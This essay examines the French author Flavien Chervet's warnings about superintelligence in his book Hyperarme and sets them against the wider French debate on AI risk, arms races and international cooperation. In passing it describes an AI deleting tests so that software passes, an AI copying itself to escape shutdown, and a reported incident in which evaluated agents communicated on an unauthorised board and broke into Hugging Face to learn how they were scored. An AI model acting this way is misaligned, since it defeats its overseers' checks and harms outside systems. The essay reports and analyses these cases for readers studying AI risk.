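# Flavien Chervet on the Risks of Advanced AI

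## Who Flavien Chervet is and what they have published on AI

Flavien Chervet is a French author, speaker and entrepreneur who teaches people to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code on request. Chervet's book *Hyperarme* (2025) is about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the library summary of the book, Chervet argues that such systems are coming and that humanity can either make AI a weapon of mass destruction or develop it through international cooperation, a choice that will determine whether people keep control of AI.

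### Public roles

The fullest list of Chervet's roles is Chervet's own, at the end of the slides for the talk *Intelligences numériques*. The slides are undated but list books from 2025, so the talk dates from that year at the earliest. Chervet's titles there are speaker, entrepreneur, author and "philo-poète", a coinage combining philosopher and poet. Chervet is also the founder of Studio Entremondes, which the slides don't describe, and co-founder and innovation director of IRIIG, a school in Lyon. Chervet leads two AI meetups, one in Paris and one in Lyon, and is also a poet and digital artist.

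IRIIG, the International Research Institute for Innovation and Growth, is a private management school, though its name suggests a laboratory. In *Cas d'écoles*, a study for Lyon's metropolitan authority, Debrandt, Denjean and Hooge (2020) found that it taught innovation management at master's level from inside a start-up incubator. Students learned largely by doing, with regular consulting assignments for start-ups and entrepreneurs in the region. The school required no background in a particular discipline and selected students mainly for qualities such as creativity, critical thinking and courage. It charged €11,000 a year. Its teaching staff of about 80, a quarter of them permanent, combined professors from established institutions with managers from business.

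The school's founding idea is loosely related to Chervet's later subject. Its founder believed that working people lack the resilience to cope with a century of industrial upheaval, and that any fixed set of skills will eventually go out of date, so students should "learn to learn and to unlearn". The study's page on IRIIG does not mention AI, but it dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The school's manifesto is optimistic about technology in general and calls innovation "the key to a better world". It appears in *IRIIG*, an undated profile on the website of CARA, a transport-industry cluster. The profile also repeats the school's claim to be the first devoted entirely to innovation management.

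Sources differ slightly on who founded IRIIG. Debrandt and colleagues name one founder, Stephan Galy, who created the school in 2019, and do not mention Chervet. *Rencontre avec Stephan Galy, fondateur de l’école IRIIG*, published by Réseau Entreprendre, a network that supports entrepreneurs, also calls Galy the founder. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the official business register, confirms the date, listing IRIIG as a simplified joint-stock company active since March 2019. These sources may not contradict Chervet, since a one-page profile that names one founder does not rule out a second, but the only evidence that he co-founded the school is his own statement.

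These jobs are in teaching, business and public speaking, and Chervet lists no research post in AI or international security. Chervet's authority therefore cannot settle a technical question such as how soon superintelligence will arrive. The lack of a research post does not count against the argument of *Hyperarme*, which has to be judged on its reasons.

### The four books

Éditions Nullius in Verba, a Grenoble press, published all four of Chervet's books on AI. Chervet describes the first, *Hypercréation* (2023), as an essay on AI and creativity.

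*Hyperprompt* (2024) is a manual on prompting, the skill of writing instructions that get useful results from a generative AI system. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot for "a letter to my landlord" will probably get boilerplate, but adding the date the boiler broke, the unanswered calls and the repair they want will produce a letter worth sending. Chervet calls the book the French reference manual on the subject, but an author's own description is weak evidence of its standing among the alternatives.

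*Hyperarme* (2025) turns to a different subject. Chervet calls it an essay on the geopolitics of AI, meaning how states compete and bargain over the technology. The title means "hyperweapon", and the subtitle, *anatomie d'une intranquillité planétaire*, is roughly "anatomy of a planetary disquiet". The small-format book has 322 pages, with graphs, tables and a glossary, so Chervet presumably had newcomers to the field in mind. The French defence ministry's digital libraries list a copy under cooperation, artificial intelligence and the military applications of artificial intelligence. Their record spells the surname "Charvet" in the title line and "Chervet" everywhere else, so a search may need both spellings.

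The book's two possible futures are named after the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that many states fund and run together. In the first, AI becomes the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history. In the second, it prompts the greatest international cooperation in history. Others have also used these comparisons. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported a warning from Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that treating the AI arms race like the Manhattan Project could backfire. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a vision for a "CERN for AI" but concedes that both labels could describe quite different arrangements.

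*Hyperarme* belongs to Les Artifices de la Création, a series that Chervet coordinates. The catalogue dates the series to 2023, the year of *Hypercréation*, so Chervet may well have run it from the start. Because Chervet was both author and coordinator, publication in the series is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than it would be if someone else ran it, though the press may have its own editors who read the manuscript closely.

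The fourth book, *HELO* (2025), is a comic about the arrival of superintelligences. Chervet classes it as "prospective", the French term for the systematic study of possible futures, which suggests that readers are meant to take the scenario seriously. In the slides, Chervet describes the book in one line, without giving the plot or indicating whether the story ends well.

In three years, Chervet went from writing about what AI can do for people who make things, to how to use it, to what governments might do with it and what it might become. The change in subject doesn't necessarily mean a change in tone, since a person can write a warning and still teach prompting as enthusiastically as before.

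This account relies on summaries, short descriptions and slides, not the full text of the books. For *Hyperarme*, the source is the catalogue record, which includes a five-sentence summary by an unnamed author. Publishers often supply such summaries, and blurbs tend to state claims more starkly than the books do, so the book may contain qualifications that the summary omits. The other three books are known here only from Chervet's one-line descriptions. The slides of the talk are the only work by Chervet used directly, and they leave out whatever Chervet said aloud. Independent reviews, which might have shown what specialists in AI or defence thought of the argument, are hard to find.

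### The terms of the debate

The summary of *Hyperarme* refers to superintelligences and keeping control, but neither it nor the slides use "alignment" or "concentration of power" as names for risks or problems. Both terms are part of the wider discussion that Chervet's warning belongs to, and readers need them to see where Chervet's position fits.

A superintelligent system would far outdo the best human experts at most intellectual work, including chemistry and planning a military campaign. Chess programs have beaten people for decades, but they don't qualify because they excel at only one thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the consequences of superintelligence in his bestselling book *Superintelligence*. Its French publisher presents the central worry as how to ensure that such a machine does not prove hostile to humanity's survival.

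Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. A programmer who asks an AI to make software pass its tests wants software that works. If the AI deletes the tests, it has done what the request literally said but not what the programmer wanted. With today's software, someone can usually notice and restore the tests.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. For example, an AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would keep running after its owners switched off the original. Poor alignment makes loss of control more dangerous, because a system with the wrong aims might resist correction to keep pursuing those aims.

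Concentration of power means that a few states, companies or people gain lasting dominance through AI. A ruler who wants to crush a protest today needs soldiers and officials to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse. If obedient machines replaced them, the ruler would no longer face that risk. The AI might be perfectly aligned with its owner in this case, and that alignment would make it useful to them.

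Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool. For instance, a criminal gang might have a model write the code for an attack on a hospital's computers, or a government might flood a neighbour's election with invented news. The system follows human orders in these cases, whereas in a loss of control those orders no longer have any effect. The summary of *Hyperarme* combines the two risks. States ordinarily choose whether to use a weapon of mass destruction, but the stake Chervet sees in the choice between the two paths is whether humanity can keep control of AI at all.

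## The argument of Hyperarme: an arms race, cooperation and the loss of control

The summary of *Hyperarme* gives the beginning and end of an argument but few of the steps between them. It starts with the arrival of superintelligence and the choice of paths, then goes straight to control, a stake it describes as "vertigineux" (dizzying). Chervet may well supply the missing steps in the book itself.

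### The argument in five steps

The full argument probably runs as follows. Steps 3 to 5 are a reconstruction, as is the mention of states in step 2, since the summary refers only to humanity.

1. Superintelligence is arriving.
2. States can each build it as a weapon, or they can build it together.
3. If they race, they have less time to make their systems safe.
4. People may then lose control of those systems.
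5. Cooperation takes away some of the hurry and so improves the odds of keeping control.

The first step looks stronger than it did when the book came out. In November 2026, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. A mathematician had produced the proof with the AI model Claude. Wang's former colleague Yann Le Cun replied that an AI still unable to drive would be a funny kind of superintelligence, as Imperatrice reported in *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver* (2026). Driving is a poor test because the term concerns intellectual tasks. Still, the proof shows great strength in only one field, and a superintelligence would need it in nearly all of them. Some French researchers reject the whole idea, including Laurence Devillers, whose interview with DirectIndustry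 is titled *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

A race might make AI development less safe. Suppose that two laboratories are six months apart and the leader finds that its new system sometimes hides its mistakes. Fixing this would take eight months. Without a rival, the laboratory could take that time, but in a race it would lose its lead. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, sees both a race toward superintelligence and a widening gap between what AI can do and the means of controlling it, according to the abstract of a seminar talk, AI-Phi's *Are We Losing Control?* The gap might widen even without a race, though, if controlling AI is a harder research problem than making it more capable.

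Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew almost the opposite lesson in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. Step 3 therefore holds best for close races. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leading country to know how far ahead it is and to prevent theft. A guest on the AI podcast Limitless doubted that the United States could prevent theft, saying that intruders were already inside American systems and that being the first to build the technology would therefore hardly count as winning.

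There is now some direct evidence for step 4. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. The incident shows that the danger in step 4 is real, since a leading company failed to contain its own agents. But the loss of control was not permanent, and it happened in a company's test rather than a state weapons programme, so it does not show that an arms race causes the danger.

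People could also lose control gradually in war. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde heads the centre for the geopolitics of technology at Ifri, a French institute of international relations. In *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) writes that the changes under way in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran are so deep that people may soon lose control of whole parts of military operations. This could happen without a superintelligence. If an enemy's drones pick targets in seconds, a commander who insists on reviewing every strike may lose the battle, so armies will be tempted to drop the review. This is probably the best support for linking an arms race to a loss of control, because the competition itself pushes people to give up control.

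The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Lost time matters only if safety takes time, and there is no explanation in the summary or slides of Chervet's talk of why alignment is hard. A reader who thinks alignment is easy could accept the first three steps and expect the race to end with one state commanding an obedient weapon, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not be a loss of control.

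### What Chervet says about each risk

Chervet's clearest statement is that the Manhattan Project path would end in a weapon more dangerous than any nuclear or biological one. The summary does not explain why. The weapon could be a machine that designs new pathogens, commands fleets of drones, or disables another country's power grid. The difference matters for the second path, because inspectors looking for a pathogen laboratory would miss a drone fleet.

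A weapon of mass destruction implies large-scale catastrophe, though not human extinction. Neither the summary nor Chervet's slides cover extinction, disinformation or the concentration of power, and neither contains a date or probability for superintelligence or disaster, though the full book may.

### The Manhattan Project and CERN

The United States Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. At its height the project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom knew only their own part of the work. Britain and Canada took part, but the Soviet Union did not, though it was also a wartime ally. The results stayed secret until the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. The government then published a general account but kept the designs secret. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed information to the Soviet Union, which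 tested its own bomb in 1949.

One episode in the Manhattan Project supports Chervet's worry about arms races. The project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had good reason to think that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued, even though Germany was in effect no longer competing.

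However, the Manhattan Project is a good model for the misuse of AI but a poor one for loss of control, where Chervet most needs the comparison. An atomic bomb has no aims, and the United States never lost control of its bombs in the way it might lose control of an AI with aims of its own. The harm came from what people chose to do with the bombs and from the spread of the technology to other states. The project also had a single customer, whereas AI companies can sell the same model to a hospital and to an army, so a government cannot lock the technology away without losing most of its civilian benefits. Before the first test, physicists could calculate whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded that it would not, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

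CERN began as a reaction against that kind of secrecy. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and the organisation was founded the following year. The convention forbids work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results. Each member state has one vote on the governing council, and richer members pay more. The arrangement has lasted seventy years, which makes it attractive to people who want states to share a powerful technology.

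CERN, however, was mostly a collaboration between friendly countries. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own joint institute at Dubna in 1956, so even in particle physics the two blocs built separate laboratories. The countries that matter most for AI today, the United States and China, are rivals, and CERN offers little guidance on how rivals might build something dangerous together. CERN can also publish its measurements of particles without harming anyone, but publishing a superintelligent system would give it to every government and criminal gang able to run it. A CERN for AI would probably have to give up the openness that makes CERN appealing.

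Companies also have much of the expertise in AI. Lausson reported in *Des milliards de simulations de collision* (2026) that CERN itself turned to the French firm Mistral in October 2026, signing a declaration of intent with it to build a large AI model for physics. The agreement is about particle collisions, not creating a CERN for AI, but it suggests that a public AI laboratory would need the companies' help, or at least their staff.

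A CERN for AI would also take time to build. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, and CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. Wang expects the coming year to be decisive, according to Imperatrice. If that is even roughly right, governments could not build a CERN for AI from scratch in time and would have to begin with something smaller, such as shared inspections.

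One historical case falls between Chervet's two paths. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The failure suggests that cooperation gets harder once one side has won the race, which is a good reason to make Chervet's choice early.

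Earlier users of the two names often had different aims from Chervet's. Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would eventually run its own project to build superintelligence, and thought that it should. Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive tasks. Chervet presents this as the dangerous path. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a bid for sole dominance would provoke rivals to sabotage it.

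Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are older and vary more. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN-like AI laboratory to speed up progress that seemed stuck. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed a European institution devoted to trustworthy AI. Neither plan would unite all the leading powers, as Chervet's "greatest international cooperation in history" presumably must.

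### Why states might race anyway

A small example from game theory shows why states might need persuading to cooperate even if the cooperative path is much better. The example does not come from Chervet. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to cooperate or race, and the numbers represent how good each outcome is for them.

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
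| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by cooperating. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by cooperating. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither state is wicked or foolish.

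If inspectors can verify who is racing and any racer incurs a penalty of 2, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. A lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If both race, each gets −1, whereas a state that cooperates with a racer gets 0.

Any penalty above 1 would deter racing if inspectors caught every racer. If they miss some, a penalty of 2 works only when they catch a racer more than half the time. If sole possession of superintelligence were worth 10 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 7. Governments are therefore harder to keep from racing when they expect superintelligence to be more powerful.

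Chervet's warning could itself change the value that governments place on racing. Suppose both governments came to believe that any race, even by one state alone, would end in a loss of control worth −5 to everybody. A state that raced against a cooperating partner would then expect −5 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, so neither state would gain by racing, even without inspectors. A book that persuaded both governments of this danger would serve part of the purpose of a treaty. But one government may believe the warning while the other still expects to get 4 by racing alone.

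The example also leaves out private companies and what inspectors would look at. Progress on both is modest. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* mention AI talks between the United States and China connected with Xi Jinping's visit of 24 September 2026. They also describe an American executive order of June 2026, on access to models before release, as the nearest domestic counterpart to verification. A domestic rule is still far from Chinese and American officials inspecting each other's data centres.

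### Objections to the two-path choice

Cooperation would ease the race, but it would not solve alignment, because scientists from fifty countries could still build a machine that none of them can control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in remarks that Storchan (2026) presented to French readers, sees no guarantee that the control problem has a solution and urges people not to cross the threshold to superintelligence. In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls on the United States, China and other countries to stop superintelligence together. Both want states to cooperate to prevent it from being built, whereas on the CERN path states develop AI together.

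Chervet could reply that a joint project makes stopping easier, because partners who find a dangerous flaw can halt together, whereas a state that halts alone may give its rival the lead. This is a fair point, but large projects build up budgets, careers and national pride that make them hard to stop. If Yampolskiy is right, whether to build at all matters far more than the choice between Manhattan and CERN, and the summary does not include the option of not building.

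A joint project might also concentrate power. The notes to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) raise the possibility that superintelligence would give unprecedented power to whoever controlled it. An international laboratory with the only such system would have that power, as would any faction that took over its management. The best answer is to divide control within the project, for instance by letting members veto any use of the system and keeping the inspectors independent of the builders. CERN's rule of one vote per state is a start, but powerful states would have much more reason to cheat in an AI project, because no member of CERN could use its research to conquer another.

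Governments also have more than two options. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Advisor from 2021 to 2025, prefers "managed competition", in which the United States and China compete hard but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict. In an interview that the podcast 80,000 Hours republished, Sullivan called the rivalry a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain can cure. Governments could also regulate the pace of development. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want a way to slow development. It also suggests that the tools still need work, since the signatories asked for help developing them.

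Deterrence is another possibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. The great advantage of this approach is that it needs no trust, but it requires good intelligence about a rival's progress, and a false alarm could start a war. In Carnegie Council's *L'IA et la guerre* (2024), the military analyst Paul Scharre and the host Anja Kaspersen warned against applying ideas of arms races and deterrence to AI. Their warning also counts against Chervet's weapon comparison.

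In Chervet's defence, managed competition and pacing are arguably weak forms of cooperation, since both require rivals to agree on limits and check that the other side keeps to them. Counting them as cooperation preserves the general advice to cooperate, but it makes "CERN" a loose name for almost any agreement and still leaves out deterrence. The two paths probably work best as the ends of a range, with most realistic policies somewhere in between.

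The choice may also direct attention to the wrong danger. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), an article from The Conversation, goes through five disaster scenarios, including biological weapons and nuclear war, and suggests that the most credible threat may be AI's effect on societies through unemployment, disinformation and division. Neither a weapons race nor a joint laboratory has much to do with those problems. Chervet could best reply that a society can recover from unemployment, and perhaps from a decade of disinformation, but not from a permanent loss of control. On that view, even a fairly small chance of losing control deserves a great deal of attention, though how much depends on the probability, which the summary does not give.

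## How Chervet presents AI risk to French audiences, and whether the tone changed

Chervet addresses a public that is wary of AI. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, France was the most pessimistic country about whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In a business guide to generative AI, De Sousa Cardoso and Parise (2023) attribute this result partly to a critical spirit and perhaps partly to a poor understanding of what AI does. This wariness may have little to do with superintelligence, since people can dislike chatbots just because they fear for their jobs.

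Chervet tells French audiences that AI is useful enough to learn, but also that it may escape human control. He gives detailed instructions for learning it, while his warning calls for action that hardly any reader could take alone.

### Essay, manual and comic

Chervet's book *Hyperarme* seems to be for general readers. Its summary describes a choice "we" face between the Manhattan Project path and the CERN path. But only governments could carry out either plan, and the summary doesn't mention anything an ordinary reader might do. A French reader persuaded by the book could write to a member of parliament or ask the 2027 presidential candidates where they stand. The book itself may well suggest something like this.

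The tone is less alarming than the title suggests. The subtitle uses *intranquillité*, an unusual word that many French readers will know from the French title of Fernando Pessoa's *The Book of Disquiet*. The word suggests lasting unease rather than panic. The summary also gives the hopeful path as much space as the dangerous one.

Readers of the manual, *Hyperprompt*, are presumably meant to practise. The comic, *HELO*, could reach people who would never open a 322-page essay on geopolitics. French adults take comics seriously. The best-selling book in France in 2022 was *Le Monde sans fin*, a comic about energy and climate by Jean-Marc Jancovici and Christophe Blain. The drawback is that a story has to show one particular future, and each added detail makes that future more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as drawn. In the slides, Chervet advertises *HELO*, which is about the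 arrival of superintelligences, with the cheerful slogan "Rejoignez l'aventure" (join the adventure).

The best evidence of how Chervet addresses a live audience is a single set of slides, because interviews, podcasts and press articles featuring Chervet are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Interviews would show how Chervet explains alignment or control when asked follow-up questions.

### The talk of October 2025

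Chervet gave the talk *Intelligences numériques* on 7 October 2025 for the tourism body of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the region around Lyon. Its subtitle places the audience "at the heart of a civilisational revolution". After a slide on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT, Chervet turned to three demonstrations.

The first was about prompting, which Chervet called a new key skill for every occupation. It began with a one-line request for a job description for an innovation project manager. In the much longer version that followed, the user was head of human resources at Vulcania, a volcano theme park near Clermont-Ferrand. The user told the AI to act as a recruitment expert, described the post, and asked for a text that drew on a page about the park's social and environmental policy and included humour and a surprising metaphor. The job required knowledge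 of generative AI tools, so the audience also learned that employers were now hiring for this skill.

In the second demonstration, the AI received a one-sentence instruction to add a hotel complex at the end of a path, "perfectly integrated" into the landscape. A developer could use such a picture to discuss a plan with the neighbours, but a dishonest one could also use it to sell rooms in a hotel that doesn't exist. The slide includes no warning about this kind of small-scale misuse.

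The third demonstration took one idea through several tools. Chervet asked the AI to act as a great jeweller, name four artists far removed from jewellery and propose a jewel inspired by each. The user picked one, and the AI condensed it into English keywords for an image generator. It then wrote a one-sentence description of an opera to accompany the jewel, and the code for a web page with the picture, the music, a poetic text and a box for the visitor's email address. Chervet promised the jewel concept in five minutes. Human control was never in doubt, because the user made the choices even though the AI did most of the work.

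The job advertisement comes closest to illustrating alignment, because the longer prompt brings the AI nearer to what the manager wants. The slides don't make this connection. The example is a good lesson about chatbots, but it could mislead people about superintelligence by suggesting that a person can always correct an AI with better instructions.

None of the text on the slides is about risk. Three headings near the end have nothing beneath them: "the music is speeding up", "from an answer to a result" and "the place of authenticity". Chervet presumably explained them aloud. The second may refer to the move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that complete whole tasks, which would have been a natural point to mention control. The file name suggests the slides may be only part of a longer set. Still, a speaker who wanted the audience to remember a danger would normally give it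 a slide, so any warning was probably a side remark.

### Did the tone change?

Chervet's enthusiasm for AI continued alongside the warning in *Hyperarme*. Chervet listed the book in the closing slides of the tourism talk, so the warning was already written when Chervet showed tourism professionals how to invent a jewel. This makes it hard to accept that Chervet simply went from enthusiasm in 2023 to alarm by 2025, as the subjects of the books suggest.

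A weaker version of the story could still be true. Chervet may have become worried about superintelligence after 2023 and kept teaching, just as doctors who worry about antibiotic resistance still prescribe antibiotics.

Chervet may also have been worried from the start. The best evidence would be *Hypercréation*, Chervet's 2023 book about creativity. If it had a chapter on losing control of AI, *Hyperarme* would look like a continuation, and without any such passage a change of mind would be more likely. The only evidence of the book's content is Chervet's one-line description, which fits either possibility.

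In one other source from 2023, De Sousa Cardoso and Parise thank Chervet in their guide as one of three outside experts with whom they compared views. They wrote the book to dismantle unfounded fears about AI, but the acknowledgement does not establish that Chervet was an optimist, since people often consult an expert to hear a different opinion.

The best-supported explanation is that Chervet fits the tone to the audience. The theme park and the hotel show that Chervet chose at least some examples for people in tourism. Chervet may well have tailored the message too, since a regional tourism body would presumably rather hear how its members can use AI than what the American and Chinese governments might do with it. However, a book summary and one set of slides are thin evidence. A recording of Chervet speaking to army officers or civil servants would help test the explanation. If Chervet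 gave them the same demonstrations and said no more about risk, the choice of audience would no longer explain the difference in tone. The explanation is compatible with either account of Chervet's beliefs, since it concerns only how Chervet presents them.

A critic might say that anyone who fears a loss of control should mention it to every audience, especially when encouraging people to adopt the technology. Wider use brings AI companies money, some of which funds the race. Chervet could reply that theme-park managers have no influence over the race, and that people who have used AI for real work are harder to mislead about it. This is a reasonable defence, but a slide on risk would have taken only a couple of minutes.

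### French doubts about superintelligence

Some prominent French figures reject the premise of Chervet's warning. Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI company Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the fascination with AI outdoing people was "very religious". Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, also quoted him as saying that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI.

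At best, this explains why people believe in superintelligence. It does not show that they are wrong, since a belief can have religious overtones and still be true. Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, and Hogg suggests this may have been a motive for playing down the danger. Such a motive would not prove Mensch wrong either, but it is a reason to ask for better arguments.

Mensch talked about work much as Chervet did when teaching. Mensch expected AI to change jobs within about two years rather than ten, and thought workers would urgently need to retrain. Someone with that view could accept nearly everything in the tourism slides and still reject *Hyperarme*.

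Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, had more technical reasons. In the November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, Devillers argued that language models deal mainly in text and have no understanding of the world or sense of context, so they would remain reactive and unable to produce a plan of action. Devillers also thought the models were reaching saturation, and that companies kept talking about superintelligence because they had invested too heavily to turn back.

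The prediction about planning is now out of date, because merely reactive programs could not have broken into Hugging Face together, as the OpenAI agents did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against saturation, at least in mathematics. It also weakens Mensch's position, because it shows that machines can do intellectual work that the best human experts had failed to do for more than 150 years.

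Devillers was right that companies profit from grand claims, and may still be right that machines do not understand a desperate person. But Chervet's warning requires only machines that pursue aims effectively and that people cannot stop, whether or not those machines understand sadness. Devillers also expected "tomorrow's power" to come from a different kind of system, one that predicts actions instead of words, so her doubt was as much about how powerful AI would be built as about whether it would be.

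Devillers's more lasting disagreement may be with Chervet's teaching. Chervet's slides present image editing as something anyone can do. Devillers saw good uses for language models in industry but opposed giving them to everyone while letting people believe false things about them. The dangers Devillers listed included emotional dependence on chatbots, suicides among children who had used them, and answers that repeat Russian propaganda. Devillers proposed teaching about AI and its ethics from the earliest years of school, of which a course in prompting would cover only a small part.

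### The French debate of autumn 2026

Less than a year after the tourism talk, the general press was covering the possibility of an AI catastrophe. In *IA hors de contrôle*, published on the consumer technology site Clubic, Rochefort (2026) described a punishing week for the AI industry in mid-September, as warnings and calls for a slowdown multiplied. He asked what the catastrophe that specialists feared would look like. The Numerama article on five disaster scenarios followed in October. It seems to be a translation of a piece that also appeared in Australia, as Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), so the French were taking part in an international discussion.

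The labour magazine NVO also took up the subject in *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), which disputed the theory that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The magazine said that the theory had resurfaced in the media since the end of the summer, although research had repeatedly refuted it, and that it helped the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation.

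The claim about research is too strong. Researchers disagree about the danger, and Segerie of CeSIA is among those who take it seriously. The point about regulation deserves more attention, since a company that warns of distant catastrophe may hope to distract lawmakers from what it is doing now. But this argument fits Chervet poorly, because the CERN path would put the most powerful AI under international control, which a company trying to keep its lead is unlikely to want. Chervet does have books and talks to sell, but speakers can sell optimistic talks as well as warnings.

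*Hyperarme* came out the year before this debate, but there is no sign that it started it. A more likely cause was a message by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic and wrote that the industry was playing with people's lives. Sanchez (2026) says in *IA : faut-il craindre d’être anéantis d’ici dix ans* that the message passed a hundred million views in one night, and that Coxon feared a future AI that improves itself without human involvement, rather than today's models.

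Raphaël Sanchez runs Generix, a French company whose software handles orders, invoices and deliveries. His response joins the two subjects that Chervet's slides keep apart. Sanchez calls Coxon's scenario a serious hypothesis but adds a slower danger, which came up in the car when his son mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where everything works and nobody suffers, but nobody chooses any more. Sanchez is investing in AI that spots anomalies and predicts delays, and he worries about the day when it makes the decisions alone.

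Chervet could have made the same point to the tourism audience without mentioning superintelligence. For example, a hotel might let an AI set its room prices and, after a few years, have nobody left who could set them without it. The owner could still switch the system off, so the hotel would not yet have lost control, but the example would show how people can gradually give control away.
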